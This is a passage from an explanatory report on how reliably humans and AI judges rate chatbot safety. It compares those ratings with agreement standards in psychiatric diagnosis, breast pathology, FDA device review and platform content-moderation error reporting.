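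Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe," 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure." In-house safety experts also labeled every conversation and disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. The experts' unsafe rate was therefore about 26 points higher than the crowd majority's.

Some disagreements followed raters' backgrounds. In one conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will wait. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. It would be strange to call either group's answer a rating error. But Homan and colleagues chose this conversation from 350 as an illustration, and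 with groups this small, a few of the 350 would show a gap this large by chance.

Across all the conversations, background explains much less. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) calculated Krippendorff's alpha within groups defined by age, gender and race. Among the combinations of race and gender that differed significantly from chance groupings, alpha ranged from 0.073 for Asian women to 0.238 for Latine women. So even a developer who hired only from the group that agreed most would get an alpha far below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. White men came second, at 0.218, and chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly 3 to 1, compared with about 2 to 1 in the whole pool. Hiring only them would raise agreement slightly and make the chatbot look safer.

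*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), the dataset in which Ghafouri's team found inconsistent raters, supports the same conclusion. In it, 100 people scored 150 prompts for harm. Demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Raters disagreed most about prompts of middling to high harm, such as one asking which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm. A demographically balanced panel may therefore miss the main differences in outlook, such as the clinical ones that divided Jafari's three psychiatrists.

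### Which disagreements are mistakes?

Not all the disagreement in DICES reflects values. Raters answer 16 questions about each conversation, so one who wrongly answers yes to a random 1% of questions would call about 15% of harmless conversations unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate sincere differences from careless ratings and badly designed questions. Homan and colleagues looked for unreliable raters partly by checking who disagreed with the others unusually often. They then inspected those raters' answers by hand, a sensible precaution because careless raters and principled dissenters can both disagree that often.

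Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to separate the causes by fitting a simple set of rules to each person's labels. A rule might be that a reply is unsafe if the user states a falsehood and the chatbot changes the subject. Comparing these rules with ones fitted to the experts' labels revealed three patterns:

- Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user said, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. This is a mistake, and better training would fix it.
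- Some thought that changing the subject was an inadequate response to a harmful remark. The experts accepted it, and the instructions didn't settle the question.
- Some objected to friendly follow-up questions about harmful topics, which the instructions also left open.

Oesterling and colleagues also found differences between groups. Millennials tended to object when the chatbot gently steered a believer in a flat Earth towards Mount Everest, while older raters tended to accept it. The fitted rules are only approximations (on one dataset, similar rules matched 71 to 83% of AI raters' verdicts), so they are better for finding disagreements to investigate than for deciding who was right. They do show that a single low alpha can result from several problems that need different remedies. Training helps with mistakes and clearer instructions help with ambiguity, but neither removes differences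 in values.

### When one rater would accept either answer

Raters can also disagree because the rating form allows only one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items with "rating indeterminacy", where a single person may find several ratings reasonable because the instructions are vague or the context is missing.

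Suppose 30% of raters choose "unsafe" for a response and 70% choose "safe." Each group may be certain, or everyone may think both answers are defensible but lean different ways when they have to pick one. In the second case, the raters agree completely that the response is borderline, but kappa is the same as it would be in a real dispute. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people choose, nobody can distinguish the two cases from forced choices alone unless the instructions specify how to choose when several answers seem reasonable.

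This matters when a developer uses human labels to choose an automated grader. In the following invented example, raters label responses "safe" when they are unsure, so the majority label for each of 20 borderline responses is "safe."

| Type of response | Number | Majority label | Flagged by grader X | Flagged by grader Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly safe | 60 | Safe | 0 | 0 |
| Clearly unsafe | 20 | Unsafe | 14 | 20 |
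| Either answer defensible | 20 | Safe | 0 | 20 |

X matches the majority label on 94 responses and Y on only 80, but X misses six clearly unsafe responses and Y misses none. If either answer counts as correct on the borderline responses, X is right on 94 and Y on all 100. If the developer wants to treat borderline responses as unsafe, X is right on only 74. Y does worse only if the developer wants borderline responses to pass, and the raters were never asked about that.

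Guerdan and colleagues found such reversals with eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when the models were compared with forced-choice labels. When they were compared with every answer that people would accept, Mistral Small ranked first, and Sonnet's decisions about what to block were 30% less consistent with human decisions.

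However, the human data contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often someone who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic," and tried a range of values based on how AI graders behaved. When they set this rate below about 20 to 30%, the best forced-choice measure selected graders almost as well as their own method. The reversal is a real possibility, but these experiments don't show how common it is with human raters.

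A developer can fix this fairly easily by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable, or by letting them tick every answer they would accept. If the labels have already been collected, the developer can recover much of the lost information by asking raters about some 100 items in both the old format and the new one.

### Can a written rule settle the matter?

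The objection to thresholds is much weaker once a developer says which standard the raters applied. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive rating, which surveys what raters believe, from prescriptive rating, in which all raters apply the one belief written in the guidelines. If the guidelines say that a reply to a suicidal user must include a crisis line, a rater who passes a reply without one has made a mistake, even if they disagree with the rule. But if raters are asked only whether the reply is safe, a split vote may accurately reflect their differing views.

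So a developer who claims that a model follows a rule can fairly be held to an agreement threshold. But many AI policies consist of principles instead of rules this specific. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) borrow the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between rules, which either apply or don't, and principles, which people have to weigh against one another. They had GPT-4o compare pairs of responses under 21 principles, and at least two principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs. For those pairs, a careful rater still has to decide which principle matters more.

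Even when the principles didn't conflict, the original human labels went against them in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) treats such cases as raters misreading or ignoring the text, and concludes that the principles people enforce can differ from the ones they write down. These figures are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be true in general, because the raters weren't working from those 21 principles and GPT-4o's reading of a principle could be wrong.

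Two studies tested written policies more directly, but with AI judges instead of people. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 56 rules and had five models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, the judges were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. One of the worst was a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit," on which the judges disagreed more than 85% of the time. However, unanimity among five judges is a demanding test. If each judge independently gave the usual answer 87% of the time, all five would agree on only half of the conversations, although any two would agree on 77%.

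In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), three leading models each received OpenAI's full published specification and judged whether responses complied with it. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time, with an overall kappa of 0.42, and much of the disagreement arose because they interpreted the principles differently. The scenarios set values against each other, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary conversations. Human raters might agree more or less often than these models did, but a long written policy doesn't guarantee agreement.

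He and colleagues reduced the disagreement by rewriting ambiguous rules, much as a government agency turns a vague statute into detailed regulations. Telling all the judges to use the same method of interpretation usually helped too. But a narrow and a broad reading of one rule sometimes led to opposite verdicts on the same conversation. A developer can get consistent ratings with either reading, but still has to choose between them.

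Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying a policy often means making a choice about values, as it did with Reese's rule against practical advice. Clarifying the policy is still an improvement if the developer publishes the rule, because outsiders can then challenge it. A developer can also let raters mark a case as unsettled by the policy, require agreement only on the rest, and report how many cases were unsettled.

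### Three ways to make the claim

One way to handle differing values is to claim only that the model follows a stated policy. If the policy allows borderline responses, the unsafe rate in the invented example is 20%. This kind of claim is the easiest to check and the one best suited to an agreement threshold. But it doesn't establish whether the policy is any good, and the developer usually writes the policy. Readers may also take "follows our policy" to mean "safe," especially if the announcement uses both phrases.

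Alternatively, the developer can report the full distribution of ratings, which in the example is 60% clearly safe, 20% clearly unsafe and 20% borderline. Average ratings can be very stable even when individual raters disagree. When Movva and colleagues split the 112 DICES raters into random halves, the two halves' average ratings correlated at 0.95, while a typical rater's correlation with the overall average was only 0.51. Reporting the distribution requires more raters (how many depends on the claim) and doesn't give a single verdict. The distribution also includes ratings from people who misunderstood the task.

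The share of raters who call a conversation unsafe also depends on who is in the pool. In DICES, which recruited roughly equal numbers from several racial groups, 59% of the 104 raters rated the lynching conversation unsafe. If the pool had been 60% White and 12% Black, with the other groups making up the rest, and each group had answered the same way, the share would have been about 48%. Someone has to decide whether the pool should resemble the country, the chatbot's users or the people most likely to be harmed.

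The most cautious option is to require the claim to hold for the strictest reasonable group of raters. The example's unsafe rate is then 40%. Oesterling and colleagues similarly suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's, so that the combined policy covers whatever any group considers harmful. This protects minorities whom a majority vote would ignore, but it accumulates errors. If ten groups each wrongly flag a different, random 5% of safe responses, 40% of safe responses are flagged by at least one group. Zhang and colleagues found that, in the scenarios where OpenAI's models differed most, all five models failed the specification 9.7% of the time by the judges' majority vote and 49.4% of the time when one judge's objection was enough.

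There may also be no single strictest group. Movva and colleagues found that the crowd was often stricter than GPT-4 about medical, legal or personal advice, while GPT-4 was often stricter about stereotypes. In mental health conversations, a rater who worries about cold replies and one who worries about risky replies are strict in opposite directions. The developer, or preferably someone independent, also has to decide which groups are reasonable.

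The strictest-group requirement is more practical for a comparison between models, because the developer can check it for each group separately. Suppose one clinician judges 30 of the old model's 100 responses undesired and 20 of the new model's 100, while a stricter clinician judges 60 and 40 undesired. They disagree about at least 30 of the old model's responses, but both find a one-third reduction. OpenAI could have reported its comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o separately for each clinician. If every clinician who rated enough responses had found a clear improvement, their disagreement on roughly a quarter of the responses would matter much less. A bias they all shared could still account for some of the improvement.

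## What reliability does clinical diagnosis require?

Medicine has several standards for how well clinicians must agree, each for a particular use, but no general minimum. A researcher choosing a questionnaire or a company running a drug trial normally works with a numerical minimum. A committee revising a diagnostic manual or a regulator reviewing a device may also look at agreement between clinicians, but normally without a numerical minimum.

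### The DSM-5 field trials

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) is the American Psychiatric Association's handbook of diagnoses. Before publishing the fifth edition in 2013, the association tested whether two clinicians using the draft criteria would give the same patient the same diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (2013) reports that 279 clinicians at 11 academic centers interviewed 2,246 patients, more than 86% of them twice, with a different clinician each time. The two interviews were between four hours and two weeks apart, so few patients would have recovered or developed a new disorder in between. The clinicians didn't know the patients' earlier diagnoses. They interviewed in their usual way, with no more training than any clinician could get once the manual was out.

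Agreement on rare disorders is hard to measure with a random sample. If 5% of a clinic's patients have a disorder, the sample needs about 560 patients to include the 28 cases required for a reasonably precise kappa. The researchers therefore oversampled patients who were likely to have the rarer disorders, then weighted the results to match each clinic's usual mix of patients. A developer could use the same method to measure agreement on rare unsafe responses.

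*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports kappas for 23 diagnoses, 15 in adults and eight in children, and labels 14 of them good or very good. The adult kappas ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, except for one newly proposed disorder whose kappa was zero.

| Adult diagnosis | Kappa, all sites | Lowest and highest site | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (mainly dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75 and 0.80 | Very good |
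| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63 and 0.69 | Very good |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 and 0.73 | Good |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.34 and 0.75 | Good |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 and 0.50 | Good |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.13 and 0.42 | Questionable |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | One site only | Questionable |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (new) | −0.004 | −0.04 and 0.19 | Unacceptable |

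These kappas are easier to understand as the chance that a second clinician repeats the first one's diagnosis. If both clinicians diagnose a disorder in a share *p* of patients, then

- after a first diagnosis, the chance of a second is κ + *p*(1 − κ)
- after no first diagnosis, the chance is *p*(1 − κ)

At the four sites that tested major depression, clinicians diagnosed it in 19 to 37% of patients. If this rate, *p*, is 30% and kappa is 0.28, the second clinician had a 50% chance of diagnosing major depression when the first had diagnosed it, and a 22% chance when the first had not. For PTSD, the chances were about 82% and 15%.

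The criteria for major depression had not changed from the previous edition, so new wording wasn't the problem. Many patients had several disorders at once. One clinician might record depression, PTSD and alcohol use disorder, while another attributed all the symptoms to PTSD. They would agree about PTSD but disagree about the other two. A rubric with overlapping categories of harm could produce the same pattern in ratings of chatbot responses.

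Reliability also varied between sites. Kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. Both sites used the same criteria and found the disorder in about a quarter of patients, so prevalence can't explain the gap.

### Were the bands too lenient?

The trials' designers published the boundaries for the table's labels a year before the results. Kappas below 0.20 were labeled unacceptable, 0.20 to 0.39 questionable, 0.40 to 0.59 good, 0.60 to 0.79 very good, and 0.80 or more excellent. The designers originally called the band from 0.20 to 0.39 "acceptable."

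The designers argued that nobody should expect psychiatric diagnosis to be more reliable than diagnosis in the rest of medicine. When two doctors examine the same patient separately, their agreement is often modest. The designers cited kappas of 0.36 to 0.60 for detecting anemia from the inside of the eyelid, 0.39 to 0.43 for skin infections, and 0.07 to 0.26 for the findings of pelvic examinations.

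Psychiatrists who had run the field trial for DSM-III, the 1980 edition, objected. Psychiatric researchers had long treated a kappa below 0.40 as poor. The DSM-III trial had counted only kappas above 0.70 as good, and its overall kappa for the main group of disorders was 0.66 when two clinicians interviewed the patient separately. The psychiatrists also pointed out that the researchers who studied skin infections had described their own kappas of 0.39 to 0.43 as poor, so that study is weak evidence that medicine accepts such figures.

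The designers replied that the DSM-III clinicians had chosen which patients to include, and that nobody had made sure the two interviews were independent. Both problems tend to raise kappa. Only three diagnoses or groups of diagnoses in that trial had 25 or more cases. The designers also said that a kappa between 0.20 and 0.40 might be acceptable for a rare disorder, because a few random errors can swamp the small number of real cases.

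The designers were probably right that the DSM-III figures were inflated. But rarity doesn't explain the result for major depression, which was one of the most common diagnoses in the trials. And the agreement other doctors achieve shows what is realistic, but not whether it is good enough for the patient. Neither side based its bands on the harm a wrong diagnosis does.

The association did not treat the bands as pass marks. It had said beforehand that the field trials alone would not decide which diagnoses went into the manual. It kept major depression and generalized anxiety disorder and added disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a childhood diagnosis with a kappa of 0.25. It left out mixed anxiety-depressive disorder.

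### Pathologists and an expert panel

The field trials measured whether clinicians agreed with one another, but not whether they were right. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared ordinary pathologists' diagnoses with a reference standard. To set that standard, three leading specialists independently diagnosed 240 breast biopsies, then met to settle the cases they disagreed on. Another 115 pathologists from eight US states each diagnosed 60 of the biopsies, giving 6,900 diagnoses.

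The four categories, from least to most serious, are benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts), and invasive cancer.

| Panel's final diagnosis | Pathologists' diagnoses that matched | Too severe | Too mild | Panel members' own first diagnoses that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
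| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | Not possible | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | Not possible | 4% | 97% |

The pathologists matched the panel on 75% of all diagnoses, but this figure depends heavily on the mix of cases. Elmore and colleagues chose a set in which 60% of the cases were atypia or DCIS. If the set had been 60% benign, 5% atypia, 10% DCIS and 25% invasive cancer, the same pathologists would have matched the panel on about 87% of diagnoses, but they would still have missed its diagnosis on half the atypia cases.

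The panel's members agreed unanimously on only 75% of the biopsies before discussing them, so the panel's final diagnoses are a reasonable but not certain reference standard. On 17 biopsies, the specialists had initially disagreed and the participants' most common diagnosis differed from the panel's. Elmore and colleagues planned extra analyses that either dropped these cases or used the participants' diagnosis as the reference, which is a sensible way to test how much a conclusion depends on the panel.

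The participants saw one slide per case and received no standard definitions. In practice, pathologists can ask for more slides or a colleague's opinion, so their accuracy may be higher. The participants' confidence did not reflect how difficult the task was, since 93% said they were confident in their assessments of breast biopsies.

Pathologists seem to disagree about atypia largely because its boundary is hard to judge, not because they follow different schools. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists reviewed the same biopsies months apart and repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of atypia cases. A pathologist who often can't reproduce their own diagnosis is unlikely to match a panel's. Jafari's psychiatrists had a different problem with boundaries and disclaimers, where one rater applied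 a strict rule very consistently.

### How the FDA handles disagreement

A company that wants to sell a diagnostic device in the United States has to show the FDA how well it works, often by comparing it with clinicians who disagree among themselves. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance, sets out what the company should report. Together with the FDA's usual approach to software that helps radiologists find abnormalities, it leads to a study along these lines:

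1. Several qualified clinicians decide the correct answer for each case, which becomes the reference standard. The company reports how many there were, their qualifications, what information they had, whether they were blinded and how it combined their answers. It also explains what it did with cases that remained unclear.
2. The company reports how much these clinicians differed from one another and, where relevant, from themselves. It then assesses whether the variation is "within commonly accepted standards" for the task. The FDA attaches no number to this phrase.
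3. A separate group of clinicians, called readers, interprets a large set of cases. In the usual design, each reader interprets every case both with and without the device.
4. The company reports sensitivity, specificity or similar measures, with confidence intervals that allow for differences between readers as well as between cases. It also reports results for important groups of patients.

Using several clinicians in step 1 reduces random error. If three clinicians are each right on 90% of cases and their errors are independent, the majority is right on about 97%. Even a perfect device would then appear to be wrong on about 3% of cases. Using several clinicians doesn't remove the errors they share, and a device that makes the same errors is scored as correct.

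A company could make its device look better by dropping the cases on which clinicians disagreed, because those are usually the hard ones. In Elmore's study, this would have removed 60 of the 240 biopsies. The FDA asks companies to explain unclear cases, which makes such a choice visible.

Step 3 needs many readers because adding cases can't make up for having too few readers. Suppose pathologists are right on 75% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between individuals. If three pathologists each read 60 different cases, the estimated average would have a margin of error of about 11 points. With 6,000 cases each, the margin would still be about 9 points. With thirty pathologists reading 60 cases each, it would fall to 3.5 points. Jafari's panel of three also had too few readers. If the readers all share the same cases, as they usually do, the study also needs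 plenty of cases, because a few unusually hard ones would lower everyone's score.

The FDA published this guidance as a draft in January 2025 and has not yet finalized it. In October 2026, it made the final version one of its top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026). The final version will still contain only nonbinding recommendations. The FDA has finalized separate guidance on planned updates to AI devices (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). In January 2026, it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Mondaq, *"Deregulation" On The Menu*, 2026).

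Regulation of generative AI is at an earlier stage. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use it, and Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. One idea in the discussion paper is to evaluate these devices somewhat like clinicians seeking credentials, by testing their knowledge and reasoning instead of testing them in every situation they might encounter. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) says that the paper is not guidance and that this approach would almost certainly need new legislation.

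In a passage DHInsights quotes, the paper also suggests judging a device against either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician in practice. The choice could matter a great deal. In Elmore's study, the participating pathologists matched the panel's final diagnosis on 48% of atypia cases, while the panel's own members had matched it on 80% at first reading. A device that matched it on 60% would do better than the typical pathologist and much worse than the panel members.

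### Minimums for instruments and raters

Numerical minimums are more common when researchers choose a measuring instrument, such as a symptom questionnaire or a rating scale. COSMIN, an international group that develops standards for health measurement, rates an instrument's reliability as sufficient if the ICC or weighted kappa is at least 0.70. The average score of Jafari's three psychiatrists had an ICC of 0.525, which is below that minimum. By the Spearman–Brown formula, researchers would need to average the scores of seven psychiatrists to reach it.

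For the reason Nunnally gave, a reliability of 0.70 is adequate for comparing large groups but poor for tracking one person over time. If a questionnaire's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.70, one patient's two scores have to differ by about 15 points before measurement error becomes an unlikely explanation. At a reliability of 0.90, they have to differ by about 9 points.

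COSMIN therefore has a second test, which compares this detectable difference with the smallest change that matters to patients. If a 5-point change matters to patients and the instrument can detect only changes of 15 points or more, the instrument fails even if its ICC is good. Unlike the general scales for kappa, this test depends on what the measurement is for. A developer could apply a similar test by naming the smallest difference in unsafe responses that would matter, then showing that rater error is too small to produce or hide it.

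Companies testing psychiatric drugs also set minimums for individual raters. The main outcome of such a trial is often a clinician's score of the patient's symptoms, so before the trial starts, the clinicians rate recorded interviews and the company compares their scores with those of experts. Thresholds vary. For a widely used schizophrenia scale with 30 symptoms, each scored from 1 to 7, one common rule requires raters to score within one point of the experts on at least 80% of the symptoms. Clinicians who fail get more training or don't rate patients, and many trials test raters again later to check whether their scoring has shifted.

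Comparing each rater with a reference standard is stricter than measuring agreement between raters, but a rule that allows one-point errors can still miss bias. A clinician who scored all 30 symptoms one point too high would pass, although their total would be 30 points above the experts'. To detect this, the company has to check the total or the direction of the errors.

Drug companies have good reason to want reliable raters, because random error in ratings makes a drug's effect look smaller relative to the spread of scores. If the true difference between drug and placebo is 0.40 standard deviations and the ratings have a reliability of 0.50, the observed difference will be about 0.28. The company then needs roughly 200 patients in each group instead of 100 to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

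An AI developer who wants to show that a new model is safer has an incentive to make ratings reliable, because noisy ratings can hide a real improvement. A developer who only wants to show that the new model is no less safe than the old one has the opposite incentive, because noise can also hide a real decline. A claim of "no significant difference" therefore needs stronger evidence of rater reliability than a claim of improvement.

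### When clinicians still disagree

COSMIN's 0.70 and the rules for trial raters are pass marks, since missing them can rule out an instrument or a rater. The FDA's recommendations on reader variability are closer to a reporting duty. FDA reviewers can still find a study unconvincing, but a company can't fail just because its kappa falls below a published threshold. The DSM-5 bands only labelled levels of reliability.

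Doctors still have to diagnose depression even though the kappa is 0.28, and the simplest way to deal with such low agreement is to collect more information. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, estimates that about two-thirds of patients in a general psychiatric practice would get a reliable main diagnosis at the first visit. For the rest, including many with major depression, it recommends treating diagnosis as a continuing process. It also notes that an earlier set of research criteria had an "undiagnosed" category for patients whose first symptoms were ambiguous, so that clinicians would examine them again later.

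Pathologists can refer a difficult case to more experienced colleagues. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* describes ten breast biopsies on which a local group had failed to reach consensus. Thirteen members of a national expert committee for the United Kingdom and Ireland reviewed the biopsies, then discussed them in two online meetings. By then doctors had removed more tissue from each patient and found no remaining atypia or cancer, and each patient's next annual mammogram was normal. These results show that the disagreement had not concealed a cancer in any of the patients, but they don't prove that the first biopsies contained no atypia.

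Some of these methods would work for AI responses. A developer could let raters mark a response as unsettled and could send disputed responses to a second panel. The developer must not count unresolved responses as safe, just as a pathologist wouldn't declare a patient healthy because two colleagues disagreed about a slide.

### Where the comparison fails

The most important difference is that doctors can follow up with a patient. Another interview, a larger biopsy or a year of observation may show which clinician was right, and a doctor can often change the treatment in time. By the time raters discuss a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user, the user has already read it. The developer may never learn what happened next, and even the user's recovery wouldn't show that the reply was safe.

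Jafari's psychiatrists all read the same chatbot responses, whereas a patient in the DSM-5 trials might tell the second clinician something they hadn't told the first, which lowered kappa. The psychiatrists' pooled ICC of 0.269 is therefore worse than it looks beside the trials' 0.28 for major depression. Doctors who look at the same X-ray or recording are a fairer comparison, and their kappas are commonly between 0.40 and 0.60, and sometimes between 0.60 and 0.80.

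Diagnosis usually concerns a condition that the patient either has or doesn't have, even if the boundary is blurred. But whether a reply should be warmer or more cautious is partly a question of values, and no follow-up test would settle it. Agreement among doctors also matters less when a later doctor can correct the first one's mistake, whereas a rater's mistake can enter a reward model and affect the replies that millions of people receive.

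AI developers can measure rater reliability more thoroughly than doctors can. Repeated interviews tire patients, and every extra biopsy carries a risk, but a hundred clinicians can read the same chatbot response without harming anyone. The main limit for developers is cost, so they have less excuse than doctors for relying on two or three opinions.

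## What error rates does content moderation accept?

The largest social media platforms publish error rates for their moderation because EU law requires it, but the law's reporting rules set no maximum. Moderation is closer to rating chatbot responses than diagnosis is, because moderators apply a written policy to huge numbers of posts and platforms routinely check samples of their decisions.

### How platforms check moderators

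To check its moderators, a platform takes a sample of their past decisions and has someone else, typically an expert reviewer or a member of the policy team, decide each case again. The first decision counts as correct if it matches the second. Meta uses such a sample to estimate precision, the share of the content it acted against that broke its rules. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that labelers judge the sampled items against Meta's policies. Two people may label the same item, with a third to break ties.

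An audit measures whether moderators follow the policy as the platform reads it. Suppose a rule against a slur makes no exception for people who quote the slur to report abuse. If a moderator removes such a post, the auditor applies the same rule and records a correct decision. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) points out that auditors share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they measure. If everyone misreads the policy in the same way, the audit overstates precision. Appeals may not expose the problem either, because the staff who decide them can make the same mistake. All three authors work at Meta, but the paper is purely theoretical and contains no company data.

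In 2019 an outside advisory group urged Facebook to compare reviewers' judgments with users' interpretation of the rules as well as with its own "correct" interpretation. Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) rejected the idea because users often don't know or understand the rules. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure how well reviewers follow the policy, but that measurement doesn't check the policy itself.

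The group also asked Facebook to publish accuracy rates. Facebook replied that "accurate" is hard to define when reasonable people disagree about the content. Ratings of chatbots present the same difficulty when raters have different values. Meta first published its global precision six years later, in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

### What the Digital Services Act requires

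The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must break these down by language. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) added a common template, which the largest platforms first had to use for the second half of 2025. It asks for three figures, which in ordinary statistical use mean:

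- **Accuracy:** the share of all decisions, to remove or to leave up, that are right.
- **Precision:** the share of removals that are right.
- **Recall:** the share of violating content that the system removes, which is another name for sensitivity.

Platforms must also describe how they calculated these figures, estimate users' exposure to violating content, and count the decisions they reversed after complaints. They can choose whether to include information about their human reviewers' accuracy.

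Agarwal and colleagues note that the rules don't specify which data a platform should use to calculate accuracy. It could re-review a random sample of decisions, or report the share of decisions that no complaint overturned. With the second method, a platform could raise its reported accuracy by rejecting more complaints. The Act also doesn't require platforms to set a target in advance, so a platform can publish any error rate without missing a target.

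### What the platforms report

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from the first reports to use the template. The table shows three platforms' overall figures for automated moderation. The last column is an estimate of how much of the tested content broke the rules. Wrong removals and misses must together account for all the errors, so this share is

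(1 − accuracy) / [1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested content that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% (rounded) | 96% | 52% | Under about 1% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

The calculation assumes that each platform's three figures describe the same set of content, which may not be true. If it is true, TikTok tested its systems almost entirely on content that broke the rules, while Facebook and YouTube tested theirs on content that was nearly all acceptable. In that case, TikTok's lower accuracy is weak evidence that its moderation is worse.

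YouTube's row shows that high accuracy can mean little when violations are rare. Out of a million videos, about 10,800 would break the rules. The system would remove about 16 of those, along with two or three videos that broke no rules. A system that removed nothing would also be 98.9% accurate. Recall may be so low partly because of how YouTube counts. For example, it may count violating videos that people removed as misses by the automated system. For ads, YouTube reported a recall of 99.96%.

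Definitions also make it hard to compare one platform's figures over time. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, before the template applied, and its figure for the second half was 91.8%. The drop seems more likely to reflect a change in what TikTok measured than a tenfold rise in errors within months. TikTok and YouTube broke their figures down by country instead of language, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

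None of these figures covers human moderators alone. Meta's global precision comes closest because it includes decisions by both people and automated systems, but Meta doesn't separate the two. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one in 11 of Facebook's enforcement actions was wrong by Meta's own standards.

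Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people produced in one quarter of 2025. This measure makes the problem sound much milder than the share of removals that were wrong, though both can be accurate. If people post 200 billion items and Meta removes a billion, 90 million of them wrongly, then 9% of removals are wrong but only 0.045% of all posts are wrongly removed. A chatbot developer could similarly report wrong refusals as a share of all conversations instead of a share of refusals.

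Platforms operate with these error rates, but that doesn't mean anyone has decided the rates are acceptable. Even a small error rate produces many mistakes at this scale. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, calculated that 99% accuracy on the 100 million enforcement attempts Meta was then making each day would mean a million daily mistakes. According to Social Media Today (2026), TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. If its precision was still 97.6%, about 2.3 million of those automated removals were wrong.

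### From sampled views to a published rate

YouTube and Meta sample what users see to estimate how much violating content they missed, because an audit of removals covers only content they took down. YouTube's violative view rate is the percentage of views that go to videos that break its rules. Meta calls its equivalent measure prevalence.

Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, explains YouTube's method. Because violations are rare, YouTube oversamples risky videos and then weights the results, as the DSM-5 researchers did with patients. An automated risk score sorts views into five groups, including one for videos without a score, and trained reviewers judge each sampled video. In Barnett's invented example, the safest group has 80% of views, of which 0.05% are violations, while the riskiest has 1% of views, of which 5% are violations. YouTube's method would take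 2,098 of the day's 4,000 sampled views from the safest group and 256 from the riskiest. It then weights each group's violation rate by its share of all views:

0.80 × 0.05% + 0.10 × 0.50% + 0.05 × 1.00% + 0.01 × 5.00% + 0.04 × 0.25% = 0.20%

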